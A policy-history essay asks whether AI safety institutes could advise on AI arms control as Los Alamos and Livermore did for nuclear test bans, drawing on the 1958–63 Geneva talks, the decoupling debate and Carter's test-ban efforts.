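# Whether AI safety institutes could play the role of national weapons laboratories in arms control

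## What the weapons laboratories and the AI institutes are

Los Alamos and Livermore are the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. During the Cold War they also supplied much of the technical judgement that the US government relied on when negotiating limits on nuclear testing. Since 2023 several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and advise ministers on the risks. If states negotiate limits on AI, they will want similar judgement, and the institutes are the obvious place to look for it, though it is much less clear whether they could supply it.

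A comprehensive test ban forbids all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Before a president signs one, somebody has to estimate how large an explosion the other side could hide, and whether American warheads will still work after twenty years without a test. Diplomats lack the technical knowledge to do this. A university physicist might manage the first estimate but has no access to the secret designs needed for the second. The adviser therefore has to have inside knowledge of the technology and also answer to the state, and very few organisations do both. The weapons laboratories did, and their work made some agreements possible and helped to stop others. An agreement on AI would raise similar questions about what a given model can do and whether anyone could tell if a party had built a forbidden one.

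### The weapons laboratories

Los Alamos opened in northern New Mexico in 1943 to do research for the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *About the Lab*). Livermore opened in California in September 1952. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (1998), the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, led the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller to press for a second laboratory. The Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American weapons programme, agreed and assigned Livermore to develop hydrogen bombs alongside Los Alamos.

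Between them, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore have designed the part that explodes in every American nuclear warhead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2024). This part consists of a plutonium core wrapped in high explosive, a second stage that may contain uranium and lithium, and the case around both. Engineers at a third laboratory, Sandia, design the non-nuclear parts that arm and fire the weapon, and fit the warhead to its missile or aircraft.

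The government owns all three laboratories, but a contractor runs each of them and employs the staff. In the 1970s the University of California ran both Los Alamos and Livermore, and it is still a partner in the two consortia that run them now. Other partners include the research organisation Battelle at both laboratories and Bechtel at Livermore. A subsidiary of Honeywell runs Sandia. The Department of Energy's *2024 corporate overview* calls this arrangement an important reason for the laboratories' lasting vitality. Under it, most of the experts are not civil servants. The laboratories' parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, has about 2,000 federal employees at headquarters and in its field offices, a number that Congress caps. More than 57,000 people work at the sites it oversees.

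The three weapons laboratories are very large. Los Alamos had a budget of $5.28 billion and 16,487 regular employees in fiscal year 2025, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory economic impact FY 2025* (2026), though the laboratory elsewhere puts its workforce at about 14,150, including guards and contractors. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab at a Glance* (2025) lists a budget of $3.71 billion and 9,340 employees. Sandia National Laboratories had $5.77 billion and more than 16,300 employees. Together, the three budgets total nearly $15 billion a year. The laboratories' parent agency asked Congress for $32.8 billion for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026).

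The laboratories' expertise on treaties has always been a by-product of their weapons work, which brings in most of their money. At Livermore, the weapons account, listed as "Defense Programs", brought in $2.38 billion, or 64% of the total. Non-proliferation and counterterrorism, probably the closest budget line to arms control, brought in $267 million, about 7%.

### What the laboratories did for arms control

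The weapons laboratories influenced arms control by doing several different jobs, and an AI institute might be well suited to some of them but very poorly suited to others.

The weapons laboratories' first job was designing weapons, and their other work grew out of it. The United States carried out 1,054 explosive nuclear tests, from which designers at Los Alamos and Livermore learned how a warhead behaves when something in it is slightly wrong. Much of that knowledge is kept in archives. The Los Alamos collections hold tens of millions of records, including records of test shots, and many exist nowhere else, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *foundation of stockpile confidence*. Someone who has spent a career with such material can say what a foreign state might learn from one small hidden explosion, and hardly anyone else can.

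Because of what they knew, the laboratory directors became advisers to the president and to Congress, and American law now protects them in that role. The U.S. Code section on *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability* of the stockpile bars anyone from preventing a laboratory director from giving professional views to the President, the National Security Council or Congress, or punishing the director for doing so. The ban applies to Senate-confirmed officials of the Energy and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the White House budget office. It covers views on the nuclear stockpile and its supporting facilities, and does not mention treaties. But a director could easily phrase an objection to a test ban as a concern about the stockpile.

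Laboratory scientists also researched how one country could detect another's tests. An underground explosion shakes the earth, so seismic stations can pick it up. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2002) recounts how its own scientists then raised the possibility that a bomb set off inside a large cavity would send out a much weaker shock. They called this decoupling, and it became a key issue in the American position in the early test-ban talks. Research on detection could therefore hurt a treaty as easily as help it, because the scientists best able to detect secret tests were also the best at thinking of ways to hide them.

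Some of these scientists went to the talks. *Laboratory and arms control*, by May, Brown, Nordyke and colleagues, all senior staff at Livermore, describes arms control as an integral part of the laboratory's mission. It notes that American delegations often included laboratory staff as members or advisers. They were there to provide technical information and make the technical arguments. A specialist at the talks can tell a negotiator the same afternoon whether a new proposal is harmless, which may not be possible for one reading a cable two thousand miles away.

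The laboratories also act as guarantors of the stockpile. A country that gives up testing needs another way to establish reliability, meaning confidence that its existing weapons would work as designed. The United States has held no explosive nuclear test since 1992. It relies instead on supercomputer simulations, experiments with the giant laser at Livermore, and a review procedure set out in the section of the U.S. Code on *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*. Each year the head of each laboratory assesses the weapon types that laboratory is responsible for, and a "red team" that includes experts from the other two laboratories challenges the findings. By December 1 the head must submit a written report, which must state whether any underground test is necessary and, if so, which one and why nothing short of a test would do. The Secretaries of Energy and Defense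 may add comments, but they must pass the report to the President "without change" by February 1. The President forwards it to Congress by March 15. If the President misses that deadline, the laboratory heads brief the defence committees themselves.

In effect, the three directors and the commander of the nuclear forces, who files a similar report, vouch every year for a policy of not testing. The directors' judgment also matters for other treaties. In July 2010 the Senate was considering New START, a treaty with Russia that limited long-range nuclear weapons. The three directors testified that the treaty would not prevent them from keeping the stockpile safe, secure and reliable, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *National Labs* (2010). If they had testified that it would, the treaty probably would not have won the two-thirds majority it needed.

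The last of the weapons laboratories' jobs was to act as counterparts to the laboratories of rival countries. Weapons designers in rival countries have more in common with each other than with most of their compatriots, and they can check each other's claims. In February 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore flew to Russia to meet the heads of its weapons laboratories. "I've been waiting forty years for this," said Yuli Khariton, the veteran scientific director of the laboratory at Sarov, as quoted in the opening of Los Alamos Science's *Side-by-Side as Equals* (1996).

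The difficulty is that the same few people often held several of these jobs at once. In 1978, while President Carter was seeking a test ban, Jeremy Stone visited both laboratories. Stone was director of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a group that lobbied for arms control. According to his account in FAS's *Public Interest Report*, the directors of both laboratories firmly opposed a ban. Harold Agnew of Los Alamos argued that it would harm the reliability of the weapons and the health of the laboratory. Stone was a partisan, and his account reads like one. Still, Agnew's second argument is a strange one for a neutral adviser to make, and a listener might wonder how much his concern for the laboratory influenced what he said about reliability.

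### The AI safety institutes

The AI institutes are far younger than the weapons laboratories. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes a first wave of three. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, the month Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. Japan set up its own in February 2024. All three governments put their institutes in civilian departments: the science ministry in Britain, the Commerce Department's standards agency in the United States, and an information technology agency under the economy ministry in Japan. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one has also been renamed.

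Araujo and colleagues found the same basic features in each institute. The institutes belong to government, which helps them get sensitive information from other agencies. They are technical bodies staffed largely by specialists, and the British and American institutes hired well-known AI researchers. They deal only with the dangers of the most advanced models, such as help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons, and leave the rest of AI policy to others. They have no regulatory power, so they cannot order a company to change a model or hold back its release. The European Union's AI Office dates from the same period and does some of the same testing, but it also enforces a law.

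The institutes' lack of regulatory power does not set them apart from Los Alamos, which never had any either. Its directors could not veto a treaty and could only persuade people who could. Araujo and colleagues even think that lacking such power helped the institutes, because it kept them small, quick and out of some political fights.

The first wave of institutes was uneven. By October 2024 only the British institute had published substantial results from its own tests. The Japanese institute had announced that it would do no research and development and planned to draw on its partners' work. Singapore, Canada and France had founded or designated similar bodies. In China a group of organisations called itself an AI safety network, but the government seemed to have little part in it. That is a serious gap for arms control, because each side needs an institute for the other's to work with.

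The institutes mainly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The testers pick a danger, such as a model helping someone break into a computer network, then write tasks that stand in for it and measure how far the model gets. The British institute's early evaluations tested whether models could assist cyber-attacks, whether they had expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology that could be used for harm, whether they could carry out long chains of actions on their own, and how easily users could bypass their safeguards. A success is fairly easy to interpret, but a failure may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers haven't found the right way to draw it out.

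Once a model is on sale, it may already be causing damage, and if the company has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall them. The institutes therefore want pre-deployment access, which is permission from a company to test a model before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute lists such access among its main assets, along with £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. But the company must agree to which version the testers see, for how many days, and with which safeguards switched off. Araujo and colleagues think that government status gives the institutes more leverage in these negotiations, since a company that refuses may face compulsory rules later. They also report that critics worry so close a relationship with industry could make the institutes less impartial.

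The central difference between weapons laboratories and AI institutes is that the state owned the bomb designs, while companies own the frontier models, those at or near the highest level of general capability. A director of Los Alamos who had to judge a warhead could send for the drawings, the test records and the people who had built it. Private firms were involved in the weapons work too, but they were hired to manage public property. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that firms built 51 of the notable machine-learning models of 2023 and governments built two, and that governments have no monopoly on the chips, the talent or the know-how. An AI institute must therefore obtain by agreement, purchase or law the access that a weapons laboratory had from the start.

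### Six questions

Many things could still make up for that, and ownership did not make the laboratories' advice good. Six questions help compare bodies as different as Livermore in 1958 and an AI institute in 2026.

1. Own knowledge: does the body understand the technology from its own work, or only from what the builders report? An adviser who relies on the builders will repeat their mistakes and may never learn what they left out.
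2. Assured access: can it examine what it has to judge even when the owner would prefer that it did not? Access that depends on goodwill is most likely to fail when the findings are unwelcome.
3. Size and continuity: does it have enough people, and a secure enough future, to keep its expertise through changes of government? Treaties can last for decades, and under the U.S. Code's *Stockpile Stewardship and Weapons Production* (2021) the Secretary of Energy had a legal duty to preserve the country's core competence in nuclear weapons.
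4. Protected advice: can its head tell a president or a minister something unwelcome and keep the job? If not, nobody outside can know whether a reassuring report reflects the evidence or the minister's wishes.
5. A seat in negotiations: do its experts work with the delegation while the text is still open? A technical flaw is cheap to fix in a draft and very expensive to fix in a signed treaty.
6. Institutional interest: what does the body itself stand to gain or lose from the decision on which it advises? An adviser whose budget hangs on the answer may well be right, but the people listening have no easy way to tell.

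## The Geneva test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963

*The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off 231 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. The fallout frightened people around the world. On March 31, 1958, having just finished a large test series, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and called on the others to do the same. The United States was about to start its own series, and President Eisenhower responded by suggesting that experts from both sides study how to police a ban. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), which draws on interviews with most of the American scientists involved, reports that the State Department drafted the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet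 leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted in May, although nobody in Washington had worked out what to do if he did.

### The Conference of Experts

The conference opened in Geneva on July 1 and lasted seven weeks. Three Americans sat on the Western panel. James Fisk, its chairman, was a vice-president of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Robert Bacher was a physics professor at the California Institute of Technology, and Ernest Lawrence directed the University of California Radiation Laboratory, which included Livermore. Their advisers included Harold Brown, an associate director at Livermore; Carson Mark, head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos; Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell; and several of the men who ran the American system for detecting foreign tests.

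The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had wanted Edward Teller of Livermore on the panel. Teller firmly opposed a test ban, and he met so much resistance that the chairman proposed Lawrence instead. Lawrence fell seriously ill during the conference, and the other Livermore scientists kept in touch with Teller by cable and telephone.

Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the Americans to treat their work as "a purely scientific technical job". The State Department sent three fairly junior officers to help. The Soviet delegation included Semyon Tsarapkin, a senior diplomat. He never spoke in the formal sessions but clearly had a large say in what his side could accept.

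Underground tests were the hardest to detect and identify. An explosion in the air scatters radioactive debris, which aircraft and ground stations can collect. A deep underground explosion may leave nothing to detect at a distance except a tremor, and earthquakes make tremors too. American seismologists thought the best way to tell the two apart was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, whereas an earthquake usually pushes in some directions and pulls in others. With a small event, however, that first movement can disappear in the earth's constant background trembling. The United States had fired only one deep underground shot, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test (equal to 1,700 tons of TNT), in Nevada in September 1957. The experts extrapolated almost everything they said about underground explosions from that test.

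The Soviet side proposed a worldwide network of 100 to 110 control posts. Western scientists estimated that it would detect and identify 5% of 1-kiloton underground explosions, half of 5-kiloton ones and 90% of 20-kiloton ones. Brown and Richard Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation in California, then calculated that catching 90% of 1-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts. Sir William Penney of Britain finally read out a compromise of about 170 posts on land, plus some ships. This network could recognise as natural about 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Between 20 and 100 such earthquakes a year would remain in doubt, and inspectors might have to visit the sites. The network would be much less reliable below 5 kilotons.

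Nobody in Washington had decided how much secret testing the United States could tolerate, which was a military and political question. Fisk tried hard to find out whether the risk in Penney's system was acceptable, but got no assurance. He had suggested that the report list all three networks with their strengths and weaknesses, but Yevgeni Fedorov, the head of the Soviet delegation, would sign only a report with one. On August 11 the two sides agreed on Penney's. Scientists with no instructions on how much risk to accept had in effect set the American negotiating position for the next three years. On August 22, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the other nuclear powers did. Diplomats began negotiating a treaty on October 31.

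### New data from Nevada

In the last weeks before the pause, the United States fired eight more underground shots, two of which produced useful seismic records: Logan, at 5 kilotons, and Blanca, at 19. The records showed that the experts had overestimated Rainier's magnitude. The analysts had averaged readings from seven nearby stations that detected it and left out three within the same radius that recorded nothing, although the lack of a signal there was a sign that the tremor was weak. The corrected magnitude was 4.06, down from 4.25.

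The change was well within the margin of error, which was 0.4 either way. But weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so an explosion that gives a slightly weaker signal has many more earthquakes to hide among. The first movement of the ground also proved harder to read than the experts had assumed. A panel under Lloyd Berkner, a scientist who ran a consortium of research universities, worked out what this meant for the Geneva network. Jacobson and Stein reproduce its estimates of how many earthquakes a year, on all continents, the network would fail to identify:

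| | As strong as 5 kilotons or more | 10 kilotons or more | 20 kilotons or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' report, August 1958 | 20–100 | – | – |
| Same network, with the new data | 1,500 | 400 | 60 |
| Same network, with better equipment | 300 | 40 | 15 |

The Western draft treaty called for an inspection of every unidentified event of 5 kilotons or more, and of a fifth of the smaller ones. The new figures therefore raised the number of inspections from at most 100 a year to more than 1,500. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told the Senate that 100 to 600 of the larger events would fall in the Soviet Union and China. Tsarapkin, by then the chief Soviet negotiator, accused the West of trying to wreck the talks or to open the way for spies, and refused for months to discuss the data.

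Burr and Montford's claim that the new American information turned out to be wrong seems a little too simple. The correction to Rainier looks sound, but the estimated number of earthquakes was much less reliable. American scientists had extrapolated the Soviet figure from records collected in 1932 and 1936. When they had better records, in 1962, they cut their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from about 100 a year to 40, and of those above magnitude 4.0 from about 600 to 170. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist who advised the White House, had warned Congress in 1960 that the uncertainty about small earthquakes was considerably larger than the whole change caused by the new tests.

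### Decoupling

Teller became director at Livermore after Lawrence died. He had doubts about the Geneva network and asked scientists at Livermore and RAND how a cheater might evade it. The president's science advisers were due to visit the laboratory in January 1959, and he wanted to show them a convincing case. The scientists considered setting off a bomb inside a mountain, in a porous container like an eggshell, and in one that would expand like a lung. None of these ideas seemed practical.

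Shortly before the visit, Albert Latter, Richard's brother and also at RAND, returned to the idea of decoupling, which Bethe had dismissed at Geneva. Decoupling means muffling a bomb by exploding it in a large cavity. In an ordinary underground test, rock is packed tightly around the device. The blast crushes this rock, which pushes hard on the rock beyond it. In a big enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to flex and spring back, so much less of the energy travels away as a tremor. Latter calculated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of about 300.

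To hide a 10-kiloton explosion this well, a cheat would need a spherical cavity 360 feet across and 3,000 feet down, and would have to dig out and dispose of nearly 700,000 cubic metres of rock without anyone noticing. Many scientists doubted that this was feasible. The Atomic Energy Commission took the possibility seriously enough to hire an oil company, since oil companies already stored their products in large underground caverns.

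For most of 1959 the public knew nothing about this. The government kept Latter's paper secret until October, partly because it feared teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat, and released it only in December. The Berkner Panel had heard Latter's figure of 300, and Bethe, a member, put the factor higher, at 700. The panel's published findings gave only a factor of "ten or more", which Jacobson and Stein call grossly misleading. As a result, people whose real worry was decoupling had to argue in public about Rainier's magnitude, and supporters of a ban could not respond to the decoupling objection because they had not heard it.

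Britain soon set off small charges of TNT in cavities, and the results tended to confirm Latter's theory. An American series with conventional explosives, called Cowboy, ran from December 1959 to March 1960 and largely confirmed it too. In 1963 witnesses before Congress still put the factor at 200 or more. But these experiments tested only the physics, not whether a government could dig the hole in secret.

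### A worked example

The Nevada shots allow a rough calculation of what decoupling meant for a treaty. In tuff, the volcanic rock in which all three took place, Rainier registered 4.06 at 1.7 kilotons, Logan 4.4 at 5 and Blanca 4.8 at 19. A straight line through these points gives:

magnitude ≈ 3.9 + 0.7 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Later tests showed that granite, a harder rock, gives a signal about twice as strong. Magnitude goes up by 1 each time the signal grows tenfold, so a doubling adds about 0.3. A 5-kiloton test in granite should therefore register a magnitude of about 4.7.

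If a cavity weakens the signal by a factor of 70, a cautious figure compared with Latter's 300, the magnitude falls by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85, to about 2.85. An ordinary test this faint would have a yield of less than a tenth of a kiloton. Even the network of 650 posts, the largest worked out at Geneva, was meant for explosions of 1 kiloton, which in tuff give a signal about ten times as strong as this one.

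More posts might help, but they would also pick up far more earthquakes. In February 1960 the United States offered to inspect only 20% of the events that the network located above magnitude 4.75. The Americans then believed that the Soviet Union had about 100 earthquakes a year above that magnitude and about 600 above magnitude 4.0, so the offer meant about 20 inspections a year. If the numbers kept rising at the same rate down to magnitude 2.85, there would be more than 9,000 earthquakes a year, and a 20% sample would mean about five inspections a day. Even the lower earthquake counts of 1962 would mean about 300 inspections a year. This extrapolates the trend a long way, but no plausible correction would bring the number down to anything Khrushchev might accept.

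American negotiators never asked for thousands of inspections. Instead they proposed to leave the smaller underground tests out of the treaty until detection improved.

### The president's own scientists

Eisenhower had a source of technical advice outside the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, he raised the standing of the President's Science Advisory Committee and made James Killian his special assistant for science. In January 1958 Killian appointed a panel under Bethe to study how a test ban would affect each side's weapons and how well the United States could detect cheating.

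Every member of the panel worked on nuclear weapons or on detecting tests, but none was a seismologist. Herbert York, then the director of Livermore, was a member, as were Brown and Mark. By Bethe's account, most members were highly sceptical of a ban at first but came to believe that further testing would help the Soviet Union catch up. They reported that a ban could be policed and that stopping tests at some point soon would be in America's interest. York and his colleagues can hardly have expected this to benefit Livermore. It may have mattered that the questions came from the White House and that the chairman came from Cornell.

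After Bethe presented the report to the National Security Council, it discussed the military balance for about 40 minutes and detection for about five, although the report gave the two subjects equal space. Ministers of any government may well divide their time in a similar way when they discuss a technical report.

The committee also made mistakes. It approved the new figure for Rainier, a decision some members later felt was too hasty. It handled decoupling better. When Latter explained his theory at Livermore, the members immediately accepted it in general terms. Even Bethe did, though the theory contradicted what he had told the Soviet scientists six months earlier.

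Late in 1959 Bethe had to go back to Geneva and, with Latter, explain the theory to the Soviet scientists. He said afterwards that he had felt "deeply embarrassed", because it implied that the Russians might cheat on a massive scale. The Soviet scientists eventually conceded that the theory was right, but said nobody had shown it would work in practice.

They conceded little else. The two sides discovered that the Russian and English texts of the 1958 report could be read as describing different seismographs. The Americans had one built to the Soviet reading and set it up in Oklahoma beside one of their own. A small earthquake occurred within eight hours, and the American instrument was clearly better at showing the first movement of the ground. The Soviet scientists held to their position anyway. Jacobson and Stein infer that they had orders not to sign anything that made detection look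 harder than it had in 1958. The meeting ended with three separate reports, and Eisenhower complained publicly of "politically guided" Soviet experts.

Bethe's later conduct is probably the best evidence that he was not simply finding reasons for a policy he liked. In the autumn of 1961 the Soviet Union broke the pause with about fifty tests in three months, and Bethe headed a panel that studied the results. In January 1962, after years as one of the best-known supporters of a test ban, he said it was "no longer a desirable goal to pursue".

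### The treaty of 1963

The two sides came close to an agreement in the spring of 1960. The treaty would have banned all tests except underground ones below magnitude 4.75, and a temporary pause would have covered those. The negotiators also agreed in principle on joint seismic research, although Soviet and American scientists did not measure nuclear tests together at each other's sites until 1988. The two sides still had to settle the length of the pause and the number of inspections. On May 1, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit that might have settled both questions collapsed.

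By early 1963 the dispute over a comprehensive ban had narrowed to a difference of a few inspections a year. President Kennedy's administration wanted seven, though his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, would reportedly have taken six, and his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, thought five enough. Khrushchev had offered two or three. None of these numbers came from a seismological calculation, and many of the American scientists had decided years earlier that the number was a political matter.

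The technical doubts still mattered in the Senate. In March 1963 Romney told Congress that the proposed system would generally miss explosions below 1 kiloton in granite, below 2 to 6 kilotons in tuff and below 20 kilotons in alluvium (loose sediment). Decoupling would raise those limits further. Scientists working on inspection would say only that it had some chance of proving that a test had taken place, and they could not estimate that chance. In May, after his staff had asked around, Senator Joseph Clark counted at most 57 votes for a comprehensive ban with seven inspections, at least ten short of the two-thirds majority it needed. A ban with three inspections would have had even less chance of passing.

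A narrower ban avoided the problem. In 1958 Senator Albert Gore proposed banning only atmospheric tests, and in 1959 Eisenhower offered a version that required control posts on Soviet soil. Khrushchev rejected Eisenhower's offer because it would let the arms race continue underground. By 1962 American officials thought they could monitor such a ban without posts or inspectors inside the Soviet Union. In May 1963 Senator Thomas Dodd, a leading critic of the comprehensive draft, joined with 33 other senators to put forward a resolution for a ban on tests that contaminated the air or the oceans. Khrushchev now agreed to a limited ban, and on August 5 the three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

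The treaty left underground testing legal. Burr and Montford call the treaty a significant success for public health, but also say it helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. The American arms control agency had seen keeping the weapons laboratories active as an advantage of a partial ban. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved the treaty only after the White House met their conditions on further testing.

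It is hard to say how much of this was due to decoupling. Khrushchev did not want foreign inspectors on any terms the Senate would have accepted, and he later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Wiesner doubted that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive ban with any number of inspections. The talks might have had the same outcome without Latter's paper. But after the Soviet Union had accepted the principle of control posts on its territory, the paper gave opponents of a comprehensive ban an objection that supporters could not refute.

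### A real problem and a stake in testing

On one reading, scientists from the weapons laboratories found a real flaw in the plan and were right to report it. The physics supports this. The people with most reason to reject decoupling accepted it, and Bethe's estimate of the effect was more than twice Latter's. If Teller had kept quiet, the Soviet Union might have discovered decoupling for itself, and the United States would have signed a treaty without knowing its main weakness.

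The other reading is that the laboratories wanted to go on testing and went looking for a reason. There is a good deal to support this as well. Teller's mind was made up before Latter did his sums. In a book that the two men published in early 1958, they compared a test ban to Prohibition and predicted that "the bootlegger will win". Testing was also the laboratories' livelihood, and their skills and morale seem to have suffered during the pause. Teller's opposition to the 1963 treaty is more telling still. Nobody needed a cavity to hide an underground test that was legal, so decoupling was no argument against that treaty, and he attacked it anyway. (The claim that only testing could guarantee stockpile reliability became central later, under President Carter.)

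It seems most likely that both readings are right.

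## The laboratory directors and President Carter's test ban, 1977 to 1980

In January 1977, his first month in office, Carter ordered his officials to study how the United States might stop testing nuclear weapons (*Presidential Review Memorandum/NSC–16*). The two superpowers were already keeping their underground tests below 150 kilotons under a 1974 treaty that the Senate had not approved, but Carter wanted to end tests of any size. According to *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010), a major aim was to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Carter's arms controllers thought that countries such as India and South Africa might give up testing if the superpowers did.

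The Soviet Union was less of an obstacle than it had been in 1963. Formal talks with the Soviet Union and Britain opened in October 1977. Within weeks the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to suspend "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which Soviet engineers used for economic projects, and American negotiators then persuaded the Soviets to accept a treaty with no end date. Much of the remaining resistance came from Americans. In 1958 scientists from the weapons laboratories had asked whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating, but twenty years later the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore, Harold Agnew and Roger Batzel, argued that the United States could not safely comply with such a treaty itself.

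### The reliability argument

A warhead may sit on a missile or in a bunker for decades, while its metals can corrode and its explosives and glues can change. Donald Kerr, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programmes, said that inspectors had found corrosion and other decay, and that such decay limited a weapon's life to 15 to 25 years. He was speaking to the Federation of American Scientists, an arms-control lobby, which published his remarks in its October 1978 newsletter issue, *Sunset Law on Federal Employees*. Kerr admitted that no weapon in the stockpile had decayed so badly that it no longer worked.

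Inspectors find decay by taking sample weapons apart, and factories then make new parts. The worry is that a new part may differ slightly from the old one, because a supplier has stopped making the original adhesive, for example, or a safety regulator has forbidden work with beryllium. A test explosion would show whether the difference matters. Without one, designers have to decide, using judgement they gained over years of predicting what a device will do, firing it and finding out where they went wrong. Under a permanent ban, these designers would retire, and their successors would never have seen a prediction fail. Small changes would accumulate while fewer people were qualified to judge them. Kerr warned publicly that confidence would fall until entire weapon systems had to leave the force.

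The military added that if Soviet scientists tested in secret below the level that American instruments could identify, perhaps with the help of decoupling, they would stay in practice and the Americans would not. A staff paper of July 1978, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) describes, concluded that the proposed treaty would in effect ban all American tests but only those Soviet tests above a threshold.

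### The White House meeting of May 2, 1978

In April 1978 the British prime minister, James Callaghan, told Carter by telephone that experts in both countries now wanted a few explosions while the treaty was in force, to check existing weapons. He doubted that anyone would take such a treaty seriously. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Carter replied that tests during the treaty would "short-circuit" its basic purpose, and that nobody had brought the question to him yet.

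Carter's senior officials discussed the test ban on May 2 in the White House Situation Room, and the minutes are in the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee* meeting. General David Jones, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, said that a test ban was not in the American interest at that time. He was worried about verification, and he cited the laboratory directors' opinion that they could not maintain adequate confidence in the stockpile without testing.

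Neither director attended the meeting. General Jones relayed their opinion and, although he had no independent means of checking it, used it as one of his two grounds for opposing the president's policy. He conceded that the directors had been talking about a treaty of unlimited length, and the officials agreed to ask them about a shorter one.

The Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department also wanted the treaty to allow experiments of three to five kilotons, which they thought would be enough to solve reliability problems. The "comprehensive" ban would then have let both sides continue firing shots two or three times as large as the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of 1957. The Chiefs may have had other reasons to favour tests of this size. In December 1977 their staff had noted that the Chiefs' preferred level (censors have removed the figure) roughly matched what the United States could verify and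 what it needed for a separate programme that exposed weapons to nuclear blasts to see whether they would survive.

Everyone except the Joint Chiefs said they could support a treaty of fixed duration, a British idea. The Defense and Energy Departments preferred three years over five and wanted the president to announce a plan to resume testing afterwards. The State Department and the arms control agency feared that such an announcement would undo the treaty's effect on countries without nuclear weapons.

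Harold Brown, the defence secretary at the meeting, had advised the Western scientists at Geneva in 1958 as an associate director of Livermore. Carter told Callaghan that Brown was willing to do without explosive tests for the life of the agreement. So the cabinet member best placed to judge the directors' claim did not think it ruled out a ban, at least not a short one.

### From an open-ended ban to three years

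The directors replied on May 5. On May 20 Carter dropped the treaty of unlimited duration and told his negotiators to seek a five-year treaty. Burr reports that the directors, the Joint Chiefs and the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, then complained that they had been left out of the decision. Their complaint seems somewhat inconsistent with the minutes of the May 2 meeting, where the Chiefs and Kerr had discussed a five-year treaty at length, though perhaps none of them saw the final paper.

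The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* for June 12 shows Carter's staff reminding the others that he had already ruled out kiloton-sized tests. Schlesinger answered that the real issue for "retaining capabilities" was then whether the treaty ran for three years or five. Carter's deputy national security adviser offered to ask him whether he wanted to reopen the matter. On June 15, Agnew and Batzel met with Carter and objected to a five-year treaty that allowed no explosions. By Agnew's account, Schlesinger arranged the meeting and it lasted almost two hours.

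On June 27 the officials considered a new position, and Schlesinger asked the directors to comment on it. Schlesinger, in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President’s Assistant*, passed on their replies and called a three-year limit "clearly preferable". Brzezinski, in *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, set out the revised terms that summer, and Carter wrote "ok" in the corner. The American position had changed as follows:

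| | Length | Explosions allowed during the treaty | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1977 | No end date | Not settled | – |
| May 20, 1978 | Five years | Below a kiloton, exact level still open | Resume tests for safety and reliability unless shown to be unnecessary |
| Summer 1978 | Three years | Less than the equivalent of 100 pounds of TNT | Carter to state his intention to resume tests unless studies showed no need |

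The laboratories' side got the treaty length it wanted but fell far short on the size of permitted experiments. Three kilotons is more than 60,000 times as large as 100 pounds. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance had argued that allowing even experiments of a few hundred pounds was too generous, because Washington would hardly want other countries to conduct them. He proposed computer simulation and stricter quality checks instead, a modest forerunner of the stewardship programme of the 1990s.

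Shortening the treaty to three years, a concession made to protect reliability, strengthened the other main objection to it, which was that a ban could not be verified. The United States had been asking for 15 seismic stations on Soviet soil, but the new directive accepted ten simpler ones for a three-year treaty. The Joint Chiefs had already objected in June that even the larger network then planned would leave a ban on all explosions essentially unverifiable.

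### Agnew's claim

About two years after he retired, Agnew gave his account of the June meeting to Mulkin in *The View from San Diego*, an interview for the Los Alamos house magazine. He said that he and Batzel had "turned Carter around" with facts, and that the president therefore did not introduce the test ban he had been planning. As evidence, he cited how many enemies the two of them had made on the other side.

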